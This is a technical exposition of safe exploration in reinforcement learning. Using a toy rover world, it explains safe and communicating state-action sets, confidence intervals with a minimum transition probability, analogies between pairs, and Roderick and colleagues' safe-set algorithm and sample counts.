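A closed list of harmless actions can still trap the rover on the plateau. Suppose the rover has practised crossing the bridge but not driving back from the plateau, and its list contains (B, wait), (B, east), (R, back), (R, bridge) and (P, wait). Once it has crossed the bridge, it may only wait, so it can't get back to the yard where it could practise the return drive. With γ = 0.9, the best policy from the plateau is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, while the rover gets 0. This shortfall recurs at every later step, so the rover's PAC-MDP count of mistakes grows without limit.

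A rover required to keep a communicating list would have left the bridge out until it had practised the return drive, and then added the bridge and the return drive together. Turchetta and colleagues likewise require a certified way back before their agent enters a new state.

Once the rover enters the crater, it cannot leave. Waiting there is worth 0, and no policy can do better from inside the crater, so a PAC-MDP count includes no mistakes from the moment the rover arrives. At most, it includes the steps the rover took while heading there, even though the best policy from the base was worth about 4.26.

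Whether waiting on the ledge counts as a mistake depends on how much risk the benchmark accepts. Leaping from the ledge has an expected value of about 3.03, including the one-in-ten chance of a wreck. If the benchmark is the policy that maximises expected reward, the rover should leap, and every step it waits is a mistake. If the benchmark must stay safe with certainty, waiting is not a mistake, because the rover has no certainly safe way off the ledge.

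A PAC-MDP agent can thus enter true islands but must avoid false ones, and it may not be able to tell them apart from outside. To establish that an island is true, it would have to show that every possible way out is unsafe. Roderick and colleagues consider this too much work and exclude both kinds. They compare their agent only with the best policy that uses returnable pairs, meaning pairs from which some policy leads back to the initial safe set with certainty and without danger. In the seven-state world, these are the six pairs around the base, ridge and plateau.

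This choice can make the agent miss out on reward. If the way down from the ridge led to a valley that the rover could never leave but where it earned a reward of 1 at every step, going down would be worth 9 from the ridge, compared with 4.74 for the bridge. The agent would never go down, and it would still be optimal by its own benchmark.

### Scoring an agent from where it has ended up

A score that starts from the agent's current state counts neither the wreck nor the descent into the crater. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds the same serious weakness in several other notions of optimality.

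The alternative is to score the agent from the start by its regret, the reward it loses by not having followed the best policy all along. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than time. But *REGAL* (2012) observes that no algorithm can guarantee this in every MDP, because the agent might be in a state from which it cannot reach the best states. Work on regret therefore assumes that the world is communicating, or nearly so. The rover's world does not qualify, because it has four separate places to end up.

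*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) compares the two standards. Slow-growing regret requires an agent to eventually do as well as was possible from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality requires it only to do as well as is possible from its current state. The paper argues that even the lenient standard is dangerous, because meeting it takes so much exploration that the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. So scoring from the current state overlooks a fall into a trap, and an agent built to meet such a standard may be driven into one. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) averages the agent's losses over all the states it visits. This keeps one early irreversible mistake from dominating the score, but it also gives a good average to a rover that spends a long life in the crater.

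Inside a communicating set the two standards nearly agree. The best long-run average reward is the same from every state, because the agent can always travel to where the rewards are. For the rover it is one half per step from the base, ridge or plateau, and the discounted values from these states differ by at most 1. After a mistake, the rover loses no more than the reward it misses on the trip back. These scores still depend on the set. A rover whose list contains only (B, wait) has a communicating set and acts perfectly within it, so a fair benchmark has to cover what the agent could have certified.

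### Is being stranded a safety failure?

Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, a policy that leads into a crater the agent cannot leave is unsafe. Under Roderick and colleagues' definition of a safe set, getting stuck there is not unsafe, because waiting in the crater has no negative reward. They require that the agent be able to return so that it can go on to act near-optimally, and their proof that it avoids harm does not depend on this requirement.

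*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that irreversibility is not itself the problem, since some irreversible actions, such as mixing cream into coffee, are harmless. The thesis calls an MDP recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, whether or not the agent can travel between them. It finds Moldovan and Abbeel's notion too narrow, and considers methods that avoid every risky action overly conservative for a learner. Engineers developing a controller, the thesis notes, routinely step in to replace worn parts or clear the workspace. Similarly, a recovery team could retrieve a rover from a crater, at some expense. The thesis models such interventions with a reset action that returns the agent to its starting state, and studies how few resets a learner needs.

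Both sides would object to the crater here, since the rover loses reward and has no recovery team. They disagree about an island that is as rewarding as the home it replaces. If rewards express everything the designer cares about, moving there does no harm, and forbidding it wastes opportunities. But a learner usually does not know how good the island is until it has explored it, and by then it cannot leave. The ability to return protects the learner against its own errors of judgement, including errors in the list of harmless actions. A rover in a crater is also safe only if the model is right that it can wait there unharmed forever, which no real battery allows. These are strong reasons to count stranding as a failure for a single machine that nobody can retrieve, but much weaker ones for a simulated robot or one in a laboratory with an operator standing by.

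### How long the way back may take

In a communicating set, the agent can be sure of eventually getting from any state to any other, but the definition doesn't limit how long this takes. Travel time matters more for safe exploration than for ordinary exploration, because the rover has to travel to the yard and back to learn about a pair. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that in any communicating set the agent can get from any state to any other within H steps with probability at least 1/2, where H is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. By the repetition argument, the expected time is then at most 2H.

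They describe the assumption as failing only in contrived cases, and give the example of a line of states where every action moves the agent forward or back with equal probability. To get n states ahead, they write, it would need a number of steps exponential in n. This is a mistake. Let the agent start at the end of the line, where it can only move forward, and let it move forward with probability p everywhere else. If hₖ is the expected number of steps to get from state k to state k + 1, then h₀ = 1 and

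hₖ = 1 + (1 − p)(hₖ₋₁ + hₖ),

because an agent that slips back has to make up the lost step and then try again. Adding up h₀ to hₙ₋₁ gives the whole journey.

| Chance of moving forward | Expected steps to go n states | For n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | just under 2n | 38.5 |
| 1/2 | n² | 400 |
| 1/3 | 4(2ⁿ − 1) − 3n | 4,194,240 |

The symmetric walk satisfies the assumption because it takes about n² steps, which is polynomial. The time grows exponentially only when the agent is more likely to slip back than to advance. At one step per second, crossing 20 states takes under seven minutes if the agent has an even chance of advancing at each step, and about 49 days if the chance is one in three. With 40 states and a one-in-three chance, it takes roughly 140,000 years.

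Whether the agent can get back depends on the best policy available to it. *On Reward Structures* considers an agent that always swims upstream in RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states along a river. From the worst starting point, this agent needs about 22 steps on average to reach the top state, but about 752 to drift down to the bottom one. It could reach the bottom faster by swimming downstream.

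The assumption is nevertheless more demanding than the example suggests, because it covers every communicating set and not just the whole world. Suppose a rover on a long sandy incline advances with probability 3/4 at full throttle and 1/3 at low throttle. At full throttle, it climbs the incline quickly. But if the rover has certified only low throttle for the climb, its list is still communicating and the same 20 states take it 4.2 million steps. It stays safe throughout, provided it has enough time. For machines with less time, Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version of their constraint, which requires the agent to be able to return within a fixed number of steps.

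## Confidence intervals for unknown transitions

Whether a list of pairs is closed and communicating depends on which next states are possible. So far we have assumed the rover knows them, but in reality it can only count the outcomes of its practice runs in the yard. It uses the counts to work out which transition probabilities are plausible, and it approves a pair only if the pair is safe under all of them.

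### From counts to a set of models

Let n(s, a) be the number of times the agent has tried a pair, and n(s, a, s′) the number of those tries that ended in s′. The natural estimate of T(s, a, s′) is the observed frequency

T̂(s, a, s′) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a).

To allow for chance, MBIE, the optimistic learner of Strehl and Littman, accepts every distribution close enough to the observed one. It measures closeness by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all next states and lies between 0 and 2. For example, a shortcut that fails one time in ten is at distance 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from one that never fails. With k states and n tries, the confidence interval contains all distributions within

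ε = √( 2[ln(2ᵏ − 2) − ln δ_T] / n )

of the observed frequencies. If the tries are independent, the true distribution is among them with probability at least 1 − δ_T. Roderick and colleagues use the same width. Readers who look up the formula will find a misprint in each paper: Strehl and Littman divide by the maximum number of tries instead of the number so far, and Roderick and colleagues give the confidence as δ_T instead of 1 − δ_T.

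The width comes from a result that *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) calls Weissman's inequality, which Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. It can be derived by bounding the error for each group of next states. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the observed frequencies overstate the probability of any group. Only 2ᵏ − 2 groups matter, because the frequencies are always exact for the empty group and the group of all states. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of overstating a single group's probability by ε/2 or more is at most e^(−nε²/2). Multiplying this bound by the number of groups, setting the result equal to δ_T and solving for ε gives the formula.

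Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) obtain tighter bounds in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, which help most when there are many possible outcomes. But no valid bound can shrink faster than 1/√n in general, because the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities only at that rate.

Suppose the rover tries to cross the practice bridge n times and succeeds every time. The rover treats the outcomes in the yard as copies of the seven states, so k = 7. With δ_T = 0.001, the interval still allows a considerable chance of ending on the slope.

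| Successful crossings | Width ε | Largest chance of the slope inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.084 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.485 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.153 | 7.7% |
| 9,396 | 0.050 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.24% |

The last column is half the width because any probability added to the slope has to be taken from the plateau, so it counts twice in the distance. MBIE also shifts ε/2 of probability, but it shifts it to the most valuable next state and plans as though that were the truth, while a safe explorer has to allow for a shift to the worst one.

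The formula assumes that tries are independent, but an agent's tries sometimes are not. Strehl and Littman describe a state from which the agent either comes back or falls into a trap, with equal probability. An agent that has tried this state m times must have come back from the first m − 1 tries, so its estimate of the chance of coming back is either 1 or (m − 1)/m, when the true chance is 1/2. A rover that learned on the real shortcut would have the same problem, since it could only make 20 attempts if at least 19 of them went well. However, few agents last long enough to collect such misleading data. Strehl and Littman prove that an agent is never more likely to observe a given sequence of outcomes than if it had drawn them independently, so an upper bound on the chance of misleading data that holds for independent tries still holds here.

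### Probabilities are zero or at least τ

To establish closure, the rover needs to know whether the chance of reaching the slope is exactly zero, but the values in the last column of the table always stay above zero. However many times the rover crosses without trouble, the confidence interval still contains distributions that give every state a small nonzero probability.

A different kind of interval would not help, because any rule that approves a manoeuvre after n tries without a slip can be wrong. If the manoeuvre slips with probability p, the rule wrongly approves it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 12% for the shortcut after 20 tries. More tries reduce this probability for the shortcut, but for any fixed n, it is close to 1 if slips are rare enough. For example, a manoeuvre that slips with probability one in ten million has a 90% chance of getting through a million tries without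 a slip, and a rover that keeps using it will eventually slip.

Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a number τ > 0 such that every transition has probability zero or at least τ. A finite MDP always has a smallest non-zero transition probability, so the assumption is that the designer knows a lower bound on it. If τ = 0.1 and the upper end of the confidence interval for moving to the slope falls below 0.1, the only possible value left in the interval is zero.

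If the agent has never seen a state-action pair lead to a particular next state, and the width of the confidence interval is below τ, the set of models keeps only those that give that transition probability zero. The set also excludes any model in which a pair from the initial safe set leads outside it, since the designer has vouched that those pairs are safe.

### The same assumption in statistical model checking

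Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to estimate how likely a system is to have some property. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, apply it to Markov chains, which are MDPs without a choice of action. In their example, a run has been moving back and forth between two states, and the goal is elsewhere. The run will never reach the goal if these states have no exit, but if they have an exit to the goal, however unlikely, the run is certain to take it eventually. Such an exit would raise the overall probability of reaching the goal from 0.5 to 1, yet it could be too rare to show up in any simulation of reasonable length.

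They solve this by assuming a known minimum transition probability, p_min, which plays the same role as τ. If a set of states has an exit, some state in the set has an exit with probability at least p_min. The chance of missing it in n visits to each state is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state without seeing an exit give 99% confidence that there is none, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007. An earlier method, which used p_min and the number of states, took a number of steps exponential in the number of states.

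The set under test comes from the same run that provides the evidence, so counting the visits that made it a candidate could bias the result. Daca and colleagues therefore formulate a stricter test that counts only the visits made after the set becomes a candidate.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extends the approach to systems with choices, where the relevant sets are end components, and to two-player games. A previous algorithm with similar guarantees needed simulations longer than the age of the universe for a chain of 12 states, while the new one often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) cites a version for long-run average rewards in discrete and continuous time.

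Ashok and colleagues also consider the case where the number of next states for each pair is known, but not which states they are or how likely each one is. This is much stronger knowledge than τ. If the shortcut were known to have exactly two outcomes, the rover could stop trying it after seeing both, which would take about ten tries on average. If the bridge were known to have only one, a single crossing would identify the support with certainty, without any statistics.

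Both papers call knowing p_min a light assumption in many realistic cases. Chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and for a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, a program can infer the bound from the description. But in these cases a description of the system already exists. A rover on unfamiliar ground has none, so its designer has to choose τ by judgement. Model checkers also sample in simulation, where reaching a bad state does no damage.

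### Borrowing evidence through analogies

The rover has no data on the real bridge, so any interval for it has to come from the yard. Roderick and colleagues define an analogy by two functions that the designer supplies. The function α matches outcomes. For each next state s′ of a pair (s, a), it gives the corresponding next state α(s′) of another pair (s̃, ã). The function Δ bounds how far the matched probabilities differ in total:

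Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ,

where the sum runs over all next states s′.

In the tightrope example, a state records which rope the walker is on and the position x along it. A step that leads from x to x′ on the practice rope also leads from x to x′ on the real one, so α matches (real, x′) with (practice, x′), and Δ = 0. Without α, the comparison would be useless, because a step on one rope never ends on the other, and the plain L1 distance between the two steps is therefore 2, the largest possible. If the practice rope behaved slightly differently, the designer could cover the difference by choosing a Δ above zero. For pairs that have nothing in common, α can match every outcome to a dummy state, with Δ = 1.

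A designer could instead group the states and treat all members of a group alike, as other researchers have done to speed up planning and exploration. Roderick and colleagues reject this because similarity may fade gradually with distance, leaving no natural boundaries between groups. In their grid world, two state-action pairs are analogous if they use the same action in nearby cells. In their platform game, the pairs must use the same action on the same type of surface (sand, ice or concrete) and differ only in horizontal position.

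To transfer an interval, the agent copies the observed frequencies from the practised pair to the other pair and widens the interval from ε to ε + Δ. The wider interval follows from the triangle inequality, because the other pair's true distribution is within Δ of the practised pair's, which is within ε of the observed frequencies. α must match different outcomes with different outcomes, since otherwise the same sampling error could be counted twice.

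If several intervals are available for a pair, the agent uses the narrowest. It does not pool them, so 1,000 tries on each of two equally good practice bridges give no narrower an interval than 1,000 tries on one.

### When the interval gives the exact support

Roderick and colleagues prove that if an interval is narrow enough that ε + Δ < τ/2, and the interval for the practised pair is correct, then the next states whose copied frequency is above zero are exactly the possible ones (the support).

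To see why, take any next state s′ of the real pair. Let q be the true probability of the matching outcome in practice, and let q̂ be its observed frequency.

If s′ is impossible, then q is at most Δ, which is less than τ/2. Every nonzero probability is at least τ, so q = 0. The outcome therefore never occurs, and q̂ = 0.

If s′ is possible, its probability is at least τ, so q is at least τ − Δ, which is more than τ/2. Because of the gap, q must then be at least τ. The observed frequency q̂ differs from q by at most ε, which is less than τ/2, so q̂ is above τ/2 and therefore not zero.

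Both halves rely on the gap for the practised pair, so τ has to be right in the yard as well as on the ridge. The proof would also work under the weaker condition that Δ and ε are each below τ, because a Δ below τ guarantees that the real pair and the practised one have matching supports.

The algorithm that computes the safe set only considers adding a pair once its interval is narrower than τ/2. To make sure the agent can eventually get intervals this narrow, Roderick and colleagues assume that every pair on the way back from the edge of the safe set has an analogue inside it with Δ ≤ τ/4. This leaves at least τ/4 for sampling error.

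### How many tries it takes

With seven states, τ = 0.1, δ_T = 0.001 and a perfect analogy, the rover needs ε < 0.05. This requires more than 2(ln 126 + ln 1,000)/0.05² tries for each pair, or at least 9,396. An imperfect analogy raises this to 26,098 if Δ = 0.02, and to 37,581 if Δ = 0.025, the most that Roderick and colleagues allow. If Δ is 0.05 or more, no number of tries is enough.

The rover can find the support with far fewer tries. Impossible outcomes never occur, so the rover can err only by missing a possible one. There are at most seven possible outcomes, and the rover misses any given one in n tries with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. The probability that it misses at least one is therefore at most 7 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 0.001 at n = 85. Roderick and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their assumptions.

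| τ | Tries needed for a width below τ/2 | Tries needed to miss no outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,396 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 939,523 | 881 |
| 0.001 | about 94 million | 8,850 |

The first number grows as 1/τ² and the second roughly as 1/τ. The second also depends less on the number of states, because every possible outcome has probability at least τ, so a pair can have at most 1/τ of them. With τ = 0.1, 88 tries are enough for any number of states, whereas the L1 interval needs about 560,000 tries when there are 1,000 states.

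Part of the difference comes from the cautious threshold of τ/2. When the rover has seen no slip, its interval limits the probability of reaching the slope to ε/2, so with a perfect analogy a width below 2τ would be enough to rule the slope out, which takes 588 tries. The rest of the difference arises because the L1 interval controls the error in all the probabilities, while the test that needs fewer tries only checks whether they are zero.

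The agent needs those probabilities for planning. Strehl and Littman prove that if a model's transition probabilities are within L1 distance β of the truth for every pair, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the value of any policy in the model is within γβ/(1 − γ)² of its true value. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the error could be as large as 4.5, when the value of the rover's best policy from the ridge is only 4.74. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with this bound, the rover would need to try each pair about 19 million times. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that acting near-optimally requires far more data than staying safe. An agent could therefore certify pairs with the test that needs less data and plan among them with the L1 interval, provided that its models also exclude the outcomes the test has ruled out.

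Designers are tempted to choose the width by experiment because these numbers are so large. Strehl and Littman did this in their tests, setting the width to B/√n and searching for the B that earned the most reward. For SixArms, a test problem with seven states, the best value was 0.08, whereas the formula with δ_T = 0.001 gives 4.85. For RiverSwim, the best value was zero, so the agent treated the observed transition frequencies as exact. This is reasonable when mistakes only reduce reward, but a rover with B = 0 would classify the shortcut as safe after a single good run.

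### A guarantee for the whole run

An agent that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk at every step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 100,000 steps. Roderick and colleagues can nevertheless limit the total risk over an endless run to δ, because all the steps rely on the same evidence. If every interval is correct, every approved pair is safe, however often the agent repeats it. The agent can come to harm only if some interval is wrong, and the number of intervals is finite however long the run.

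By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong. The bound holds whether or not the intervals are independent. These are far from independent, since the interval computed after 101 tries of a state-action pair shares 100 outcomes with the one before it.

The agent ignores any outcomes after the first m tries of a pair, so it computes at most |S||A|m intervals from its own data. Roderick and colleagues follow Strehl and Littman in setting

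δ_T = δ / (2|S||A|m),

which keeps the combined chance of a wrong interval to δ/2. They use the other half of δ for the bound on the number of suboptimal steps. Borrowed intervals need no allowance of their own, because they are correct whenever the original intervals and the analogies are.

This stronger guarantee requires only modestly more tries because δ_T appears only inside a logarithm. For the rover's 14 pairs and δ = 0.001, δ_T falls to about two in a billion, but the number of tries needed for a width below τ/2 rises only from 9,396 to about 20,000. The test that needs fewer tries becomes 14 × 7 × 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.001, which requires 110 tries if the rover applies this test once to each pair. For near-optimal behaviour, m must be much larger. The bound of Roderick and colleagues depends on the smallest of several quantities, including τ and the tolerated loss times (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9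 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, that product is 0.001, a hundredth of the rover's τ.

An agent that never stops updating must divide δ unequally, since infinitely many equal shares would each have to be zero. This matters in practice because Strehl and Littman found that removing the limit m improved performance in experiments. Daca and colleagues have a similar problem, because they do not know in advance how many candidate sets a run will produce. They require more visits each time a new candidate appears. For example, the allowed error could be δ/2 for the first candidate, δ/4 for the second and so on, which never adds up to more than δ. With p_min = 0.01, each halving requires only about 69 more visits to each state.

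### If τ or an analogy is wrong

The allowance δ covers only bad luck in sampling. Suppose the designer sets τ = 0.1, but a manoeuvre has a slip with probability below 0.1. The table gives the chance that the rover never sees the slip during practice and so approves the manoeuvre.

| True chance of a slip | Missed in 85 tries | Missed in 9,396 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | almost never |
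| 1 in 100 | 43% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

The extra tries that the L1 interval requires are unnecessary if τ is right, but they provide some protection if it is too high. A single slip puts the slope in the estimated support, however rare slips are. But the slip only helps if it happens before the rover classifies the manoeuvre as safe, because the algorithm of Roderick and colleagues never removes pairs from the safe set.

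Data can show that τ is too high, but not that it is low enough. If the rover slips nine times in 9,396 tries, a τ of 0.1 is too high, because a slip with at least that probability should have happened about 940 times or more. If the rover never slips, a slip with a probability below τ is still possible. Setting τ too low does no harm except to require more practice, sometimes much more. A τ ten times lower requires about ten times as many tries for the less demanding test and about a hundred times as many for the L1 interval.

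The rover cannot detect a wrong analogy by practicing more. Suppose the real bridge is icy and sends the rover onto the slope one time in ten, while the practice bridge is dry and never does. The true distance between their transition distributions is 0.2, but the designer has set Δ = 0. Each dry crossing then narrows the interval around the wrong distribution, and the rover approves the icy bridge. If the designer had set Δ = 0.2, the interval would never have become narrow enough for the rover to approve it.

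Small errors in Δ do no harm as long as τ is right and α matches the outcomes one to one. If one pair has a possible outcome that the other lacks, at least τ of probability must shift to other outcomes, so the L1 distance is at least 2τ. An analogy with a claimed Δ of τ/4 would therefore have to understate the distance by a factor of at least eight to miss a dangerous outcome.

The designer can also get α wrong. For the shortcut, α should match the slope with the level sand in the yard. If α matches the slope with a dummy state instead, the rover concludes that the real shortcut cannot end on the slope, even though it records every slip correctly.

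The rover collects its own data once it starts using the icy bridge, but it keeps relying on the borrowed interval because that one is narrower. The rover skids after ten crossings on average, and by then the interval from its own data is still about 1.5 wide and rules out very little.

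## Computing the safe set and exploring inside it

By practising in the yard, the rover learns which next states each manoeuvre can lead to, but this isn't enough to judge a state-action pair on its own. The bridge leads only to the plateau, but the rover should cross it only if it knows a safe way back. The drive back is useless until the rover can get to the plateau. An agent that considered one pair at a time would never approve either, so it has to approve them together. Roderick and colleagues do this with Algorithm 2 in their paper.

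### Algorithm 2

The procedure starts with a generous list of pairs and deletes those that fail a test.

1. List every pair outside the current safe set whose reward is not negative and whose confidence interval is narrower than τ/2.
2. Keep only the pairs that the agent has some chance of reaching from the current safe set, using pairs from that set and from the list.
3. Keep only the pairs from which the agent has some chance of getting back to the current safe set, again using only pairs from that set and from the list.
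4. Delete any pair with a possible next state in which neither the list nor the current safe set contains an action. Repeat until no such pair is left.
5. If steps 2 to 4 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise, add the remaining pairs to the safe set.

If the intervals are correct, the threshold in step 1 ensures that the agent knows the exact support of every listed pair. The later steps use only these supports, so they are graph searches. Step 2 searches forwards from the safe set. It marks the listed pairs in states the agent can already reach, adds their possible next states, and repeats. Step 3 searches backwards, marking the pairs that may lead directly into the safe set, then the pairs that may lead to a state with a marked action, and so on.

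Although the method tolerates no risk, step 3 can accept any chance of return, however small, because step 4 ensures that the set is closed. Inside a closed set, the agent can keep trying until it returns.

The procedure takes little computation. Every pass except the last deletes at least one pair, so a list of 12 pairs needs at most 13 passes. The agent doesn't have to run the procedure after every try, because as long as the intervals are correct, the result can change only when another pair's interval becomes narrower than τ/2. Apart from (B, wait), the rover has 12 harmless pairs to consider, so it needs at most 12 runs however long it practises.

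### A run on the rover world

Suppose the rover has practised every manoeuvre enough that all its intervals are narrow. Its current safe set consists of the yard, the track to the base and (B, wait). Step 1 lists the 12 other harmless pairs. These include the shortcut and the slide, because neither has a negative reward.

| Pass | Step | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, reaching | nothing | the rover can get to every listed pair |
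| 1 | 3, return | (R, down), (C, wait), (D, slide) | nothing leads out of the crater or the wreck |
| 1 | 4, closure | (R, shortcut), (L, leap) | both may end on the slope, which has no action left |
| 2 | 3, return | (R, climb), (L, wait) | the leap was the only way off the ledge |
| 3 | all | nothing | |

The rover adds the other five pairs. Besides the yard and the track, its safe set now contains (B, wait), (B, east), (R, back), (R, bridge), (P, wait) and (P, return). These are the same six pairs it could have worked out from a full description of the world.

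The ledge shows why the procedure needs an outer loop. The ledge passes the return test the first time because the leap gets the rover back to the ridge nine times in ten. The closure test then deletes the leap but keeps the climb, since the rover can wait on the ledge unharmed. If the procedure stopped there, the rover could climb to the ledge and never come down.

Testing closure before return would handle the ledge in one pass, but neither order works in every case. Suppose the ridge also had a chute that takes the rover to the plateau nine times in ten and to the crater otherwise. The chute would pass the closure test because the rover can wait in the crater. It would also pass the return test because the rover may land on the plateau and drive home, but that test would delete waiting in the crater. The crater would then have no allowed action, and only a second closure test could remove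 the chute.

The procedure also has to repeat the reaching test. Without the bridge, the rover could get to the plateau only by the shortcut. The first pass would delete the shortcut but leave the two pairs on the plateau, from which the rover could certainly drive home. The second pass would remove them because the rover could no longer reach them. Keeping them would do no harm, but the set would not be communicating.

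*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) grows a safe set for random environments in a similar way, with states instead of pairs. It expands the set to all states that it estimates to be immediately safe. It then keeps only the states with a guaranteed way back to the initial safe set, and finally only those the agent can reach without leaving the states that passed the earlier tests. The stated purpose of the return test is to keep the agent from getting stuck, so that it can continue exploring.

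### When the way back is uncertain

Suppose the rover has practised everything except the drive back from the plateau. The list starts with 11 pairs, and the return test treats the plateau like the crater because waiting is the only action the rover has practised there. The test deletes (R, bridge), (R, shortcut) and (P, wait), along with the descent, waiting in the crater and the slide. The closure test deletes the leap, and the second pass deletes the climb and waiting on the ledge. Only (B, east) and (R, back) remain. The rover may drive to the ridge and back, but it may not cross the bridge, even though where the bridge leads is known.

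Without the return test, eight pairs remain: the same two, the bridge, the descent, the climb, and waiting on the plateau, in the crater and on the ledge. Together with (B, wait), they form a safe set in which the rover will never come to harm. But the rover has four permitted actions at the ridge, and three of them lead to places it can't leave. If it chose among the four at random, it would strand itself after an average of 1.3 visits to the ridge. On the plateau, it would be on a false island, unable to practise the drive that could take it home.

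An explorer with a plan would do better than one that moves at random, but it could still get into danger. In this small world, a rover planning to learn the return drive would go to the yard and not cross the bridge. But if the plateau also had a patch of sand that resembled another stretch of the rover's route, the rover might cross the bridge to practise there, because every pair on the way would be on its list.

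### Why the result can be trusted

Let Z be the safe set before the procedure runs, and let C be the pairs the procedure adds. The designer must ensure that the initial safe set is safe and communicating. The proofs show that each run preserves these properties if all the confidence intervals are correct.

The new set is safe. No pair in C has a negative reward, since step 1 leaves such pairs out. The agent knows the exact support of every pair in C, and the last closure test found an action in C or Z for every possible next state. Z was already closed, so the union of Z and C is closed too.

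The union of Z and C is also communicating. The last pass deleted nothing, so every pair in C passed all the tests at the same time. The agent therefore has a positive probability of getting from Z to any state in C, and of getting from there back to Z. It can already get from any state in Z to any other, so it has a positive probability of getting between any two states in the union. Because the union is finite and closed, the agent can do this with probability 1.

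The procedure also leaves out nothing it could have added, by the same argument as for the largest safe set. If a group K of pairs from the original list would form a communicating set together with Z, then each pair in K passes the tests for reaching, return and closure as long as all of K is still on the list. No pair in K can be the first removed, so all of K stays. The result therefore contains every such group, which makes it the largest communicating extension of Z that the agent's current intervals allow. In formal verification terms, the procedure finds the maximal end component around the current safe set, within the part of the world whose supports the agent knows.

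This is also why the procedure starts with a long list and prunes it. Growing the set from below would require finding a suitable group to add, and a group can be large. For example, a loop of 50 one-way passages that starts and ends at the base is communicating as a whole, but it stops being so if a single passage is left out. Pruning leaves the whole loop in the set, so the procedure doesn't have to search for it.

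Maximality ensures that the safe set grows once practice has shown that more actions are safe. It plays no part in avoiding harm, since a set that never grew would also be safe. But without it, the rover could practise the bridge and the return drive forever and still not be allowed to cross, and no one could bound the time it spends exploring.

### Deciding what to practise

Algorithm 2 uses data to compute which actions the agent may take, but the agent still has to choose which data to collect. In Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), Roderick and colleagues use the task to guide that choice, because exploring everything the agent can reach would waste time on manoeuvres it will never need. The agent switches among three policies.

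The goal policy is the best policy in the most favourable model the intervals allow, as in MBIE. Before following it, the agent works out which pairs the policy would use from the starting state. If all of them are in the safe set, the agent follows the goal policy. Otherwise, it explores.

The explore policy takes the agent to pairs inside the safe set that would yield useful data. It is rewarded only for reaching these pairs, not for the task's own rewards. The task's discount factor would be a poor choice for planning these routes. With γ = 0.9, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 10⁻⁴⁶, so a planner could hardly distinguish a distant useful pair from none. A discount factor based on the travel time H avoids this. With 2^(−1/H), for example, a reward H steps away keeps half its value.

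The agent has checked the goal policy only along the route from the starting state, but it usually finishes practising off that route. In the yard, the goal policy might choose an action outside the safe set. The switch policy therefore brings the agent back to the route, and does so again whenever chance moves it off.

Since all three policies use only pairs in the safe set, the proof of safety doesn't depend on when the agent switches between them.

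To find useful data, the agent looks at the edge of the safe set, where the goal policy first selects a state-action pair that the agent may not use. It checks whether the safe set contains an analogue of this pair that it has not yet tried often enough, and if so, it goes there. If the agent has already learned all it can about the pair, the search moves outward to all the actions in the pair's possible next states, then to the next states of those actions, and so on. The search covers more than the intended route because the agent may have to return by a different one.

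At the start, the rover's intervals rule out almost nothing outside the initial safe set. The rewards are known, and only the drive back from the plateau has one. In the most favourable model, driving east takes the rover straight to the plateau and the "return" drive leaves it there, so it earns 1 at every step after that. This plan is worth 9 from the base, about twice the true optimum of 4.26.

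The first pair outside the safe set is (B, east), so the rover goes to the yard and practises driving east. It learns that the drive leads to the ridge, but Algorithm 2 cannot approve the pair yet because the rover knows no way off the ridge. The rover then turns to the five manoeuvres available on the ridge. When it has learned enough about driving back, Algorithm 2 adds (B, east) and (R, back) to the safe set at the same time.

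Suppose the rover has by then practised all five. The most favourable route now uses the bridge, and the search moves on to the plateau. The rover practises waiting there and driving back. Algorithm 2 then adds the bridge and both actions on the plateau. Every pair on the route from the base is now in the safe set, and the rover drives out to collect its reward.

It has practised eight manoeuvres and skipped the other four: the leap, the slide, waiting in the crater, and waiting on the ledge. It would skip more in a world with a hundred craters.

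The search can also fail. In a world without the bridge, the rover would plan to use the shortcut. It would find that the shortcut may end on the slope, practise the slide, and learn that sliding leads to the wreck. Once it had nothing left to learn about a way back from the slope, it would mark the shortcut as unsafe and plan again without it. It would reject the climb and the descent in the same way, and then stay at home, with a value of 0.

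### How much practice this takes

If the total risk allowed for the run is 0.001, each of the eight manoeuvres needs about 20,000 tries before its interval is narrow enough. The rover must therefore make roughly 160,000 tries before it may cross the bridge. But Algorithm 2 uses the intervals only to find the supports, so with the less demanding test from the previous section, 880 tries in all would be enough.

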